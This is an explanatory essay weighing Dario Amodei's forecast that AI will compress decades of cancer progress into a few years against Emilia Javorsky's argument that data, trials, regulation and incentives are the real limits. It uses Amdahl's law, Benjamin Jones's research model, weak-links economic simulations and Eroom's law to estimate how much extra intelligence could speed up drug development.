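# Is Curing Cancer Limited by Intelligence or by Institutions, Money and Time?

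## The claim, its opponents, and how a cancer treatment reaches patients

Cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide, more than 600,000 of them in the United States. Several heads of AI companies have said that their technology could prevent most of those deaths within a decade or so. Many physicians, drug-company executives and biotech writers answer that medicine is short of other things: measurements that nobody has taken, time to watch patients in trials, workable rules, and a way to pay for cures. The dispute matters outside medicine because the promised cure is a leading argument for building more capable AI quickly. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, says that if the promise is true, anyone who slows AI down is in effect letting people die.

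### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the fullest statement of the hopeful view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that "powerful AI" would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and called this the "compressed 21st century".

Powerful AI is Amodei's term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. It runs in millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The 5 to 10 years start when such a system exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses 2027 as its working example.

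Amodei bases his forecast on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or to intervene in them, drives more than half of progress in biology. His favourite example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. He thinks talent limits the rate of such discoveries, because the same few people keep making them, often on small budgets and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. Because many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, he expects that a very large workforce could pursue them at the same time and speed up progress tenfold. He does not predict a hundredfold speed-up because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

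Amodei's argument is weakest at the step from discovery to medicine. He writes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. That may be true, but it happens slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and the first approval of a CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, came in late 2023. Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so only huge studies can detect the benefit. Drugs with large effects go faster, and the Covid vaccines took nine months. His argument therefore depends largely on whether AI would produce cancer drugs with effects that large.

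Amodei thought it possible to reduce both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers remaining. He argued that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so human science was already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. But a rate that falls by 2% a year is down 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, and it takes almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Compressing a century of progress at that rate into a decade would be a huge achievement, but it would still fall short of his figure. To reach 95%, he must also assume that the century being compressed would have brought faster progress than the past few decades, which is possible.

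In November 2026 Amodei repeated the forecast with fewer qualifications. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. The timing was close to that of the 2024 essay, which had put the results 7 to 12 years away on an aggressive timeline. But Amodei had then expected some stubborn cancers to persist, and the new forecast makes no such exception. The 2024 version is better to argue with because it includes his reasons.

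### Javorsky's reply

Emilia Javorsky is a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. In March 2026 she argued in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky 2026) that grand societal challenges are "rarely intelligence-limited problems but systems-limited ones". In her two-page summary, she drops the "rarely" and describes such challenges as limited by data, regulation and incentives, not by intelligence.

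In the strongest form of her argument, she imagines that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, arrives tomorrow. It would learn medicine from a literature full of findings that do not replicate, and from health records that hospitals designed for billing. Biology has no short list of first principles from which to calculate the missing facts, so somebody would have to measure them. Trials of new drugs in people would still have to last as long as the disease takes to respond or return. Regulators would still have to approve the drugs and insurers would have to pay for them, under rules that often reward long treatment over cure. She argues that more intelligence would remove none of these obstacles, but that people could start reforming several of them now. She adds that the rapid growth of biomedical knowledge has so far done little to increase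 drug approvals or reduce cancer deaths.

Javorsky's argument concerns a more capable system than the one Amodei describes. If it holds for superintelligence, it holds even more strongly for millions of very good virtual scientists. She is therefore trying to prove more than she needs to.

Both writers have something to gain. Javorsky's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause large AI experiments, and in 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A ban is easier to defend if it would not deprive the world of a cure for cancer. The institute also promoted her essay with a contest that offered gift cards for memes. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it in late November as a $1 trillion public company. *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될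 것* (박, 2026) reported that it has also begun its own drug discovery and bought biotech start-ups. The same article reported that Amodei said in August that most people find the promise to cure cancer deceptive, and that the best way to persuade them would be to do it. The subject is also personal for both. Javorsky's father died of oesophageal cancer, and *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) recounted that Amodei spoke on the day of the listing about a treatment that came too late for his own father.

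People outside the institute have made Javorsky's case too. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, a writer on clinical-trial policy, argues that regulation and "the grind of clinical trials" will hold medicine back more than ever once AI is good, and that billions spent on faster laboratory research will leave that problem where it is. Vas Narasimhan is a more surprising doubter. He runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, and he rejects the idea of a cure within 5 to 10 years. (He also runs a business whose profits depend on drugs being hard to make.)

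### What exactly is in dispute

The slogan "intelligence is not the bottleneck" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Hardly anyone holds the most extreme position, that more intelligence would add nothing. Javorsky writes that today's AI "already addresses real intelligence and efficiency gaps in drug development", and the roadmap on her project's site, *AI vs Cancer*, begins with more support for AI tools. An example of a useful AI system therefore doesn't refute anyone's actual position.

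A more serious claim is that intelligence adds less than its advocates say. 赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, reports Narasimhan's figures for how much it might add. A new drug now takes 12 years on average, and Narasimhan expects AI to cut that to 8 within the next ten years. He hopes that the share of drug candidates entering human trials that eventually win approval will rise from 8% to 12%. Narasimhan, who uses AI throughout his company, thus foresees development taking a third less time and half again as many candidates succeeding, whereas Amodei foresees a tenfold acceleration. Narasimhan's reason is that people understand only about 5% of what goes on in the human body, by his company's estimate, so a model has much less to learn from than it does in programming or language. The 5% can only be a figure of speech, since nobody knows how much there is to understand, but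 drug companies do track development times and success rates.

His numbers also cast doubt on the timeline. If drugs still take eight years to get from the lab to patients at the end of the decade, most of those available to patients in 2036 will have to be in the lab by 2028.

The remaining claim is that, whatever AI adds, another investment would add more per dollar. Whether Amodei is right about the science doesn't settle this. Javorsky compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private markets will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The budget is 1.3% of that spending. The comparison is a striking illustration of priorities but a weak argument about returns, because investors are buying data centres to sell software of every kind, and few of them would otherwise have paid for cancer research. To support the claim,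 someone would have to compare what the next billion dollars would buy in cancer research and in AI.

"More intelligence" can also mean several things. It can mean better analysis of existing data, such as software that reads scans or ranks compounds, and here the objection "garbage in, garbage out" applies. It can also mean many more expert researchers, who read everything and think up experiments but still have to wait for the same mice and the same patients. Javorsky replies that the world already has an oversupply of brilliant scientists. This is only half convincing, because a scientist without a grant is evidence that money is short, and we learn little from that about what the unfunded work would have found. Amodei means AI that plans and directs the experiments, invents new instruments and eventually helps to reorganise the trials. He says that confusing this with data analysis is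 the most common misconception he meets. Much of the disagreement over the later stages of drug development is about this broader meaning, because an AI system can give a hospital or a health ministry excellent advice and have no power to make anyone take it.

### What "cancer" and "cure" mean

Cancer is a name for more than 200 diseases in which cells multiply when they should not, invade their surroundings and often spread. These diseases differ in the tissue where they start, the mutations that drive them and how they respond to treatment, so two people with lung cancer may need entirely different drugs. After the investor video, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) objected in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, "Cancer is more than one thing." Cells also differ within a single tumour, which is a major reason treatments stop working.

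A mutation in the gene EGFR drives some lung cancers. Drugs that block the mutant protein shrink most of these tumours, typically for about a year. Then the cancer grows back, and in roughly half of patients the returning cells carry a second mutation, T790M, which protects them from the drug. Chemists designed another drug, osimertinib, that kills cells with T790M, but further mutations make tumours resistant to it too.

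A rough calculation shows why combining drugs can help. A tumour of one cubic centimetre can hold a billion cells. Suppose that one cell in ten million resists drug A. Treatment with drug A then leaves about a hundred cells, which regrow into a resistant tumour. Suppose the patient takes drug B at the same time, and one cell in ten million resists it too, independently. Only one cell in a hundred trillion resists both, and the chance that the tumour contains even one is about 1 in 100,000. Combinations of drugs now cure most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, partly for this reason. In other cancers the assumptions often fail, because one change in a cell can defeat both drugs, or because the patient cannot tolerate both at full dose. Researchers can use intelligence to think of promising combinations, but they have to test them in patients to learn which ones patients can survive.

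"Cure" is also inexact. Remission means that tests find less cancer, and complete remission means that they find none, though cells too few to detect may remain. Long-term control means living with the disease. Many people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, for example, take a daily pill and can expect a nearly normal lifespan. Prevention stops the disease from starting, as vaccination against human papillomavirus does for most cervical cancer.

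Governments tend to count deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age, because in an ageing population the number of deaths can hold steady while each person's risk falls. Survival rates are a poor substitute because earlier diagnosis can raise them even if nobody lives longer. A man who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if doctors found the tumour when he was 64, but not if they found it when he was 67.

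Amodei's 95% covers new cases as well as deaths. Curing every patient would not change the number of new cases. Reducing that number requires stopping cancers before they appear or very early in their development. A preventive drug has to be given to healthy people, who accept few side effects and most of whom would never have developed the disease. Showing that such a drug works can take thousands of volunteers and many years.

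### From target to patient

A new cancer drug usually passes through the stages below. The lengths are typical ones. Stages overlap, and individual drugs vary a great deal.

| Stage | What happens | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | Researchers choose a molecule in the body to act on, then find and refine a compound that does so | 2 to 3 years |
| Laboratory and animal tests | They test whether the compound slows tumours in animals and what doses are poisonous | 1 to 2 years |
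| Phase I | A few dozen people receive rising doses, to establish safety and dose | 1 to 2 years |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients receive the drug, to look for early signs of effect | 2 to 3 years |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the new drug or the usual treatment, by chance, to measure benefit | 3 to 4 years or more |
| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence | About a year, less for urgent drugs |
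| Payment and use | Insurers or health services decide whether to pay, and doctors take the drug up | Months to several years |

Phase I cancer trials usually enrol patients, because many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy volunteers. Phase II often uses a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Phase III may wait for that outcome itself, often survival, which takes longer when patients do better. After approval, each country or insurer decides whether to pay for the drug, which in parts of Europe can take more than a year.

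Of Narasimhan's 12 years, about 4 come before the first human trial and about 8 go to trials and approval. Novartis finds AI most useful in the first 4 years, where it saves up to 2. He thinks regulators might require less testing if researchers could show that they reliably predict how a drug will behave in people, but for now he sees no way to avoid testing in animals and then in humans.

The 12 years also leave out the science that comes before anyone has a target. For imatinib, the first of the daily pills for chronic myeloid leukaemia, that science began in 1960, when researchers in Philadelphia noticed an odd chromosome in patients' cells. It took until the 1980s to work out that the chromosome produces a faulty enzyme that drives the disease, and until the 1990s to make a compound that blocks it. Human trials began in 1998. In Phase I, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients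 on adequate doses, and the US regulator approved the drug in 2001 without waiting for Phase III results. This history fits Amodei's argument, since the science took about four decades and testing a drug that plainly worked took three years. But chronic myeloid leukaemia is unusually simple, with one dominant fault in nearly every patient, while most common tumours have many.

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is a step or input that limits progress, so that easing it would speed things up while improving the others would add little. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II trials to a toll booth with a single slow lane, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. AI speeds up drug design, but the drugs must still get through Phase II. A systems-level bottleneck is one that lies in institutions, rules, funding, data collection or delivery, and this is the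 kind Javorsky means. Several constraints can bind at once, and they differ from one cancer to the next. Doctors have no drug that works for long against most pancreatic cancers, so better ideas would help a great deal. Vaccines against the virus that causes most cervical cancer have been on sale since 2006, but many girls in poor countries still have not had a dose.

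## How a bottleneck limits what extra intelligence can add

Amodei agrees that bottlenecks exist, and he suggests treating intelligence the way economists treat labour or capital. They look at the marginal return, which is what one more worker or machine adds while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. For intelligence, Amodei suggests asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The returns to intelligence are how much faster people reach a goal when they apply more or better intelligence and all other inputs stay fixed.

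Amodei names five things that can keep the returns to intelligence low. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one, so he accepts that a cancer cure may take some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the benefits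 of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The fifth is physical laws, which intelligence cannot change.

Amodei expects speed, data and complexity to be the main limits in biology, with human constraints also mattering once a treatment reaches clinical trials. This overlaps a good deal with Javorsky's list of data, regulation and incentives. The two disagree mainly about how tight the limits are and how long they will last. Amodei thinks intelligence will make it possible to get around many of them over time. Before judging that, it helps to know how much a limit slows progress while it stays in place.

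### Amdahl's law

The basic arithmetic comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any project whose steps follow one another. Suppose the whole project takes 1 unit of time, a share p of that time goes to steps that AI can speed up, and AI makes those steps s times as fast. The other steps still take 1 − p, and the faster ones now take p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

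speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). That is the ceiling, however good the AI becomes.

For example, a drug might take 12 years to develop, including 4 before the first human trial. If AI cut those 4 years to zero, development would still take 8 years, a speed-up of 12/8, or 1.5 times.

Most of that gain comes early. Doubling the speed of the laboratory stage saves 2 years, doubling it again saves 1 more, and the next doubling saves 6 months. Returns to intelligence can therefore be high today and low soon afterwards, simply because there is less laboratory time left to save. In this illustration, meeting Narasimhan's forecast of 8 years would save as much time as eliminating the laboratory stage altogether, even though the forecast sounds cautious next to Amodei's.

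Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to research projects. If reading the literature and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the main benefit of better hypotheses, which is that they can make some of the other 95% unnecessary. A team that picks the right target on its second attempt instead of its tenth saves eight rounds of experiments.

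Amdahl's law assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged, which is often false in drug development. If every new cancer drug worked as well as imatinib, and so went from first human trial to approval in three years, and laboratory work took no time, development would fall from 12 years to 3, a fourfold speed-up. Even these extremely generous assumptions produce less than a tenfold speed-up.

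In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the same arithmetic to teams of people and AI agents. The work that can't be shared out is the work that needs human judgement because it is new to the AI. Liang finds Amodei's forecast consistent with this, reading it as a large speed-up of the routine part of scientific work.

### Delay and throughput

Amdahl's law, used this way, is about delay, the time from an idea to a treatment, while the claim of a century of progress in a decade is mostly about throughput, the number of useful treatments that arrive each year. Either can change without the other. If two distilleries both age their whisky for 12 years, one can sell ten times as many bottles as the other, provided it filled ten times as many barrels 12 years ago.

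Slow trials delay every drug, but they don't determine how many work. Suppose companies put 100 candidates a year into human trials, trials and approval take 8 years, and 10% of candidates succeed, which is close to the industry's record. That produces 10 new drugs a year. If AI chose candidates so well that 50% succeeded, the same number of candidates would produce 50 drugs a year, even if trials and approval still took 8 years.

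But if the better candidates start entering trials in 2027, approvals stay at 10 a year through 2034 and rise to 50 only in 2035.

| Period | Approvals at 10% success | Approvals if success rises to 50% for entrants from 2027 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2036 | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| 2027 to 2046 | 200 | 680 | 3.4 |

Each side of the dispute tends to cite only one of these quantities. Javorsky and Teslo focus on how long trials last, while Amodei's case for a tenfold acceleration depends on how many discoveries a huge workforce could pursue at once. (Narasimhan is an exception, since he gives figures for both development time and success rate.) Delay matters much more to a forecast about the next decade than to one about the century. Because Amodei's forecast covers a decade, he needs both more good drugs and faster trials. The sceptics can't conclude that AI will add little just because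 trials take years, since a fivefold rise in throughput would be one of the largest advances in the history of medicine even if it began in 2035.

The computing literature makes a similar distinction. Liang cites Gustafson's law, which the computer scientist John Gustafson proposed in 1988 in reply to Amdahl. Gustafson pointed out that people who get more processors often take on a bigger job in the same time rather than finish the same job sooner.

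Shorter trials increase throughput when places in trials are scarce. If hospitals can run 400 trials at a time and each lasts 4 years, they can start only 100 a year. Halving the length would let them start 200. A higher success rate also means more Phase III trials, which are the largest and most expensive. For 50 of every 100 candidates to win approval, at least 50 have to go through Phase III, and today most candidates fail before they get there. The fivefold gain therefore assumes that somebody pays for the additional Phase III trials and finds the patients.

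### Benjamin Jones's model

The whisky and the drug pipeline are easy cases because each has one obvious slow step. Research consists of many tasks, and AI will be good at some and useless at others, and it will improve at different rates across them. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He opens the paper with Amodei's remark about the marginal returns to intelligence and uses the model to try to calculate them.

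Let Z be the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as how long patients with a certain cancer live. The rate at which Z improves, written Ż, depends on the work that researchers get done on each task:

Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

The tasks are spread along a line from 0 to 1, and r(j) is the output of task j. The constant ζ sets the scale. The exponent φ is above zero if past progress makes further progress easier, and below zero if it makes further progress harder.

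The important parameter is θ, the complementarity between tasks, which determines how strong the bottlenecks are. The bracket averages the task outputs, and θ sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. As θ falls, the worst tasks count for more, until at minus infinity only the worst one matters. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which Benjamin Jones uses for his main examples. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) gave a simple case. Suppose researchers have a productivity of 1 at every task in some cancer problem, and then become infinitely productive at half of the tasks. Their average productivity becomes infinite under the ordinary average, but rises only from 1 to 2 under the harmonic average.

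People can do every task in the model, and machines can do a share γ of them. "Machines" here means AI but also microscopes, centrifuges and other equipment. Output on each task is

r(j) = m(j) · x(j) on a machine task, and r(j) = H · l(j) on a human task

where x(j) and l(j) are the amounts of machinery and labour that go into the task, m(j) is the machine's productivity at it, and H is human productivity, which Jones takes to be the same for every task. He combines the separate machine productivities into one index, which is again an average that leans towards the weaker ones:

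M = [ (1/γ) ∫₀^γ m(j)^(θ/(1−θ)) dj ]^((1−θ)/θ)

A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines to make Ż as large as possible. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine does more per dollar than a person would.

For small improvements in the machines, the answer to Amodei's question is the machines' share of research spending, which statisticians already measure. If that share is a fraction s, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by s%. Labour makes up about two-thirds of spending on research and development in American and OECD figures, so Jones sets s at one-third. A 1% improvement in machines then speeds up progress by a third of 1%.

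For a large improvement, by a multiple λ, the rate of progress rises by

η = [ 1 − s(1 − λ^(−b)) ]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

At θ = −1, b is one-half. As λ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s)², which is 2.25 when s is one-third. Infinitely good machines would therefore slightly more than double the rate of progress if they did only the tasks that machines do now.

The square comes from two gains. At θ = −1, a group of tasks that takes a third of the budget also accounts for a third of what holds progress back, so removing it gives a speed-up of 1.5, as in the drug illustration. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on those tasks to the human tasks, which pays for 1.5 times as much work on them. Multiplying the two gains gives 2.25.

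Machine spending also includes buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI accounts for half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.44. But the ceiling rises steeply if AI also takes over work that people do now. The third column below gives the gain from the improved tasks alone, and the last column adds the gain from spending the savings elsewhere. The 50% row follows from Jones's formula, and the other figures in the last column are his own examples.

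| AI is infinitely productive at | Share of today's spending that goes to all other tasks | Gain before spending the savings | Gain in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Those and 25% of human research tasks | 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Those and 50% of human research tasks | 1/3 | 3 times | 9 times |
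| Those and 90% of human research tasks | 1/15 | 15 times | 225 times |

Jones also asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, the figure Amodei uses. AI would have to take over roughly half of human research tasks, and if it took over only that many, it would have to be infinitely productive at them. At 60% of tasks, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80%, ten times. Once AI is fairly good, then, the number of tasks it can do matters more than how well it does them. Automation alone isn't enough. If machines currently do half the tasks for a third of the money, and machines no better than these took over everything, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If they cost as much per unit of work as people do, it wouldn't speed up at all.

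This doesn't fully support either side. Javorsky's imagined superintelligence, limited to the tasks machines do today, would still speed up progress by 44% or more, a large gain for a problem said not to be limited by intelligence. Amodei's powerful AI would speed up progress tenfold only if it did more than half of human researchers' work, as he expects it to. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller ones in drug development. He gives the example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize. It solved an important problem at enormous scale, but he doesn't expect it to increase the discovery of cancer drugs tenfold, because so much of the later work happens in a wet laboratory.

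### How far to trust the numbers

The results depend heavily on θ, and nobody has measured it for AI in cancer research. Jones takes −1 from work he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated how the individual records of scientists and inventors on teams in hundreds of fields combined to produce the impact of their joint work. The weaker members' records counted for more than an ordinary average would imply, and θ was about −1 in the median field. This is good evidence about co-authors, but it applies much less directly to a laboratory with unlimited computing and the same number of mice. Human scientists also differ from one another far less than an infinitely productive machine differs from a person, so the calculation applies the estimate well outside the range of the data.

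Modest changes in θ make a big difference. At −0.5, the gain from infinitely good machines is 3.4 times instead of 2.25. At −0.2 it is 11 times, which would be enough for Amodei's tenfold acceleration without AI taking over any human tasks. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar example about AI research, where computing power stays fixed and the amount of AI labour grows. The ceiling in that example is about 32 times with the parameter at −0.2 and 2 times at −1.

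Better data might not quickly settle how much a bottleneck limits what extra intelligence can add. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily computing and researchers substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using figures from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave different results from the same data. AI companies are an easier case than cancer research because most of their work happens on computers.

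Jones also argues informally for strong bottlenecks by pointing to earlier advances in research tools. Statistical software can do in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and microscopes extend human sight almost without limit, yet he sees no sign that economics or biology sped up to match. He admits that progress in economics is hard to measure. The examples are still persuasive evidence about machines that do one thing extremely well. They are weaker evidence about AI that could also do many of the surrounding tasks, and that case is different for reasons that follow from Jones's own model.

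The model also keeps input prices fixed. Jones argues that this is reasonable because research and development is only about 3% of the economy, so a laboratory that hires more people hardly affects wages. But if AI made every cancer laboratory short of the same inputs at once, their prices would rise. The 225-fold result depends most on fixed prices, because it requires a laboratory to buy 15 times as much of the remaining human work. If that work is treating and monitoring trial patients, there aren't 15 times as many trained nurses to hire, and for a rare cancer there may not be 15 times as many patients. Without the extra purchases, the gain would still be 15-fold.

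Finally, a stage of research can take a small share of spending but a large share of calendar time. Watching for two years to see whether a tumour returns can be cheap compared with manufacturing the drug. A laboratory can spend its savings on more trials, but it can't use them to shorten that wait. Jones calculates progress per dollar, so his model is much better suited to throughput than to delay. Machines take a third of research spending and the laboratory stage takes a third of Narasimhan's 12 years, but this match is a coincidence.

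The multiples also describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. If φ is low because the easier discoveries come first, the acceleration fades as researchers use up those discoveries.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster discovery in one field may improve people's lives less than expected, because other bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. Benjamin Jones notes that a person needs several organs to work at once. Someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so a large rise in healthy lifespan requires progress against many diseases. He sees the same pattern in the economy, where the sectors that improve slowly hold back overall growth.

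In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate how this might develop. They call the slow tasks "weak links". They model the whole American economy, not medicine, and measure success by income. They describe bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which can be converted to θ. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to θ = −1. They choose a σ of 0.3, which corresponds to a θ of about −2.3 and means tighter bottlenecks than in Benjamin Jones's examples.

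If AI did a third of the economy's work, measured by cost, with infinite productivity, output would rise to 1.5 times its original level at σ = 0.5, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Amdahl's law gives the same result. This calculation holds the labour and capital in the other tasks fixed; if the resources AI freed moved into those tasks, output would rise to 2.25 times its original level. At σ = 0.3, with labour and capital in the other tasks again fixed, output would rise by only 18%. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would add less than 2% to output.

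The history of computers is one piece of evidence for weak links. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. Computing became so cheap that businesses use far more of it while spending a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if other things are holding them back.

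In the simulations, the share of automated tasks grows over time. Automation produces more ideas, better ideas lead to better machines, and these take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run two main versions:

- In the first, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Machines gain on people by 3.6 percentage points of productivity a year, and about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks become automated each year at the start. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
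- In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, gaining 9.5 points a year, and the initial automation rate is about 4%. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes would become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people.

The infinite income is an artefact of the equations, but the years before it are informative. Even with very fast automation, the largest gains come decades after the start, once nearly all the bottlenecks are gone. In the slow scenario, income over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

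The figures are preliminary. The March 2026 paper projects growth near 10% in 2040 in the fast version. By May, slides for a talk by Charles Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, had raised this to 13%. The historical estimates are less reliable than their precision makes them seem. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call their "heroic measurement". When they halve the resulting automation rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people across private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

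Critics have mostly objected that the simulated automation is too slow. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades, but Bayesian Investor expects the economically necessary tasks of this kind to need people for only about four more years. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. How long people will be needed is the right point to dispute, since the strength of a human bottleneck hardly matters once people are no longer the bottleneck, but his date for the robots is much less certain. He still expects other limits after 2030, such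 as energy.

His objection is weaker for cancer than for the economy. Robots could run laboratories day and night, and might eventually do much of the work of a clinical trial. But trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients, and that waiting involves no labour for robots to take over.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a criticism that applies more directly to medicine. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task is holding them up. For a drug company, that would mean using AI to find earlier signs that a treatment works, or to predict which candidates will fail before anyone tests them in patients. Coey adds that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from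 other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself, and that AI may change the parameters the economists estimated from past data. He concedes that suggesting such changes to the model is far easier than building one that includes them.

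## Why drug research grew more expensive and most candidates fail

For sixty years drug companies had better and better tools for solving the problems that slowed them down, yet they got fewer new drugs for each dollar. Javorsky bases her most testable argument on this history. She argues that if more knowledge and more scientists brought few extra cures, more machine intelligence will probably disappoint too. The puzzle is real, but some of her numbers are out of date, and one was never a measurement.

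### Eroom's law

From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years, falling about a hundredfold overall. Jack Scannell, then a stock analyst, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in a 2012 paper. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

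Meanwhile, the tools of drug research were improving about as fast as computer chips. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. It also reports that machines read DNA over a billion times faster than in the 1970s, and that working out a protein's shape with X-rays takes at most a thousandth of the labour it took fifty years earlier.

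The 2012 paper proposed four causes. Scannell called one the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new pop song would be hard to sell if every Beatles record were free and nobody tired of them, and a new blood-pressure pill similarly has to compete with old pills that work well and cost pennies. He also blamed a "cautious regulator", because the authorities ask for more evidence after each drug disaster and rarely drop a requirement later. Companies tended to "throw money at it", adding staff and projects because being first to market paid so well. They also had a bias towards basic research and brute force, believing that knowing more molecular biology and screening more compounds would give them more drugs that work in patients.

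More intelligence would help with some of these causes more than others. It could overcome the Beatles problem only by finding new drugs that are much better than the old ones. Overspending raises the cost per drug even if good drugs are no harder to find. The bias towards brute force is the most interesting cause because it is a mistake about method that a wiser industry might have avoided.

Scannell later put more weight on how past successes push research towards difficult diseases. According to Scannell's OECD chapter, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, generic drugs filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill over 90%, often at around a tenth of the branded price. Companies therefore move from diseases that medicine treats well to those where it has mostly failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and some cancers that have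 spread. If so, Eroom's law is weak evidence against the idea that intelligence limits progress, because the problems became harder while researchers' tools improved.

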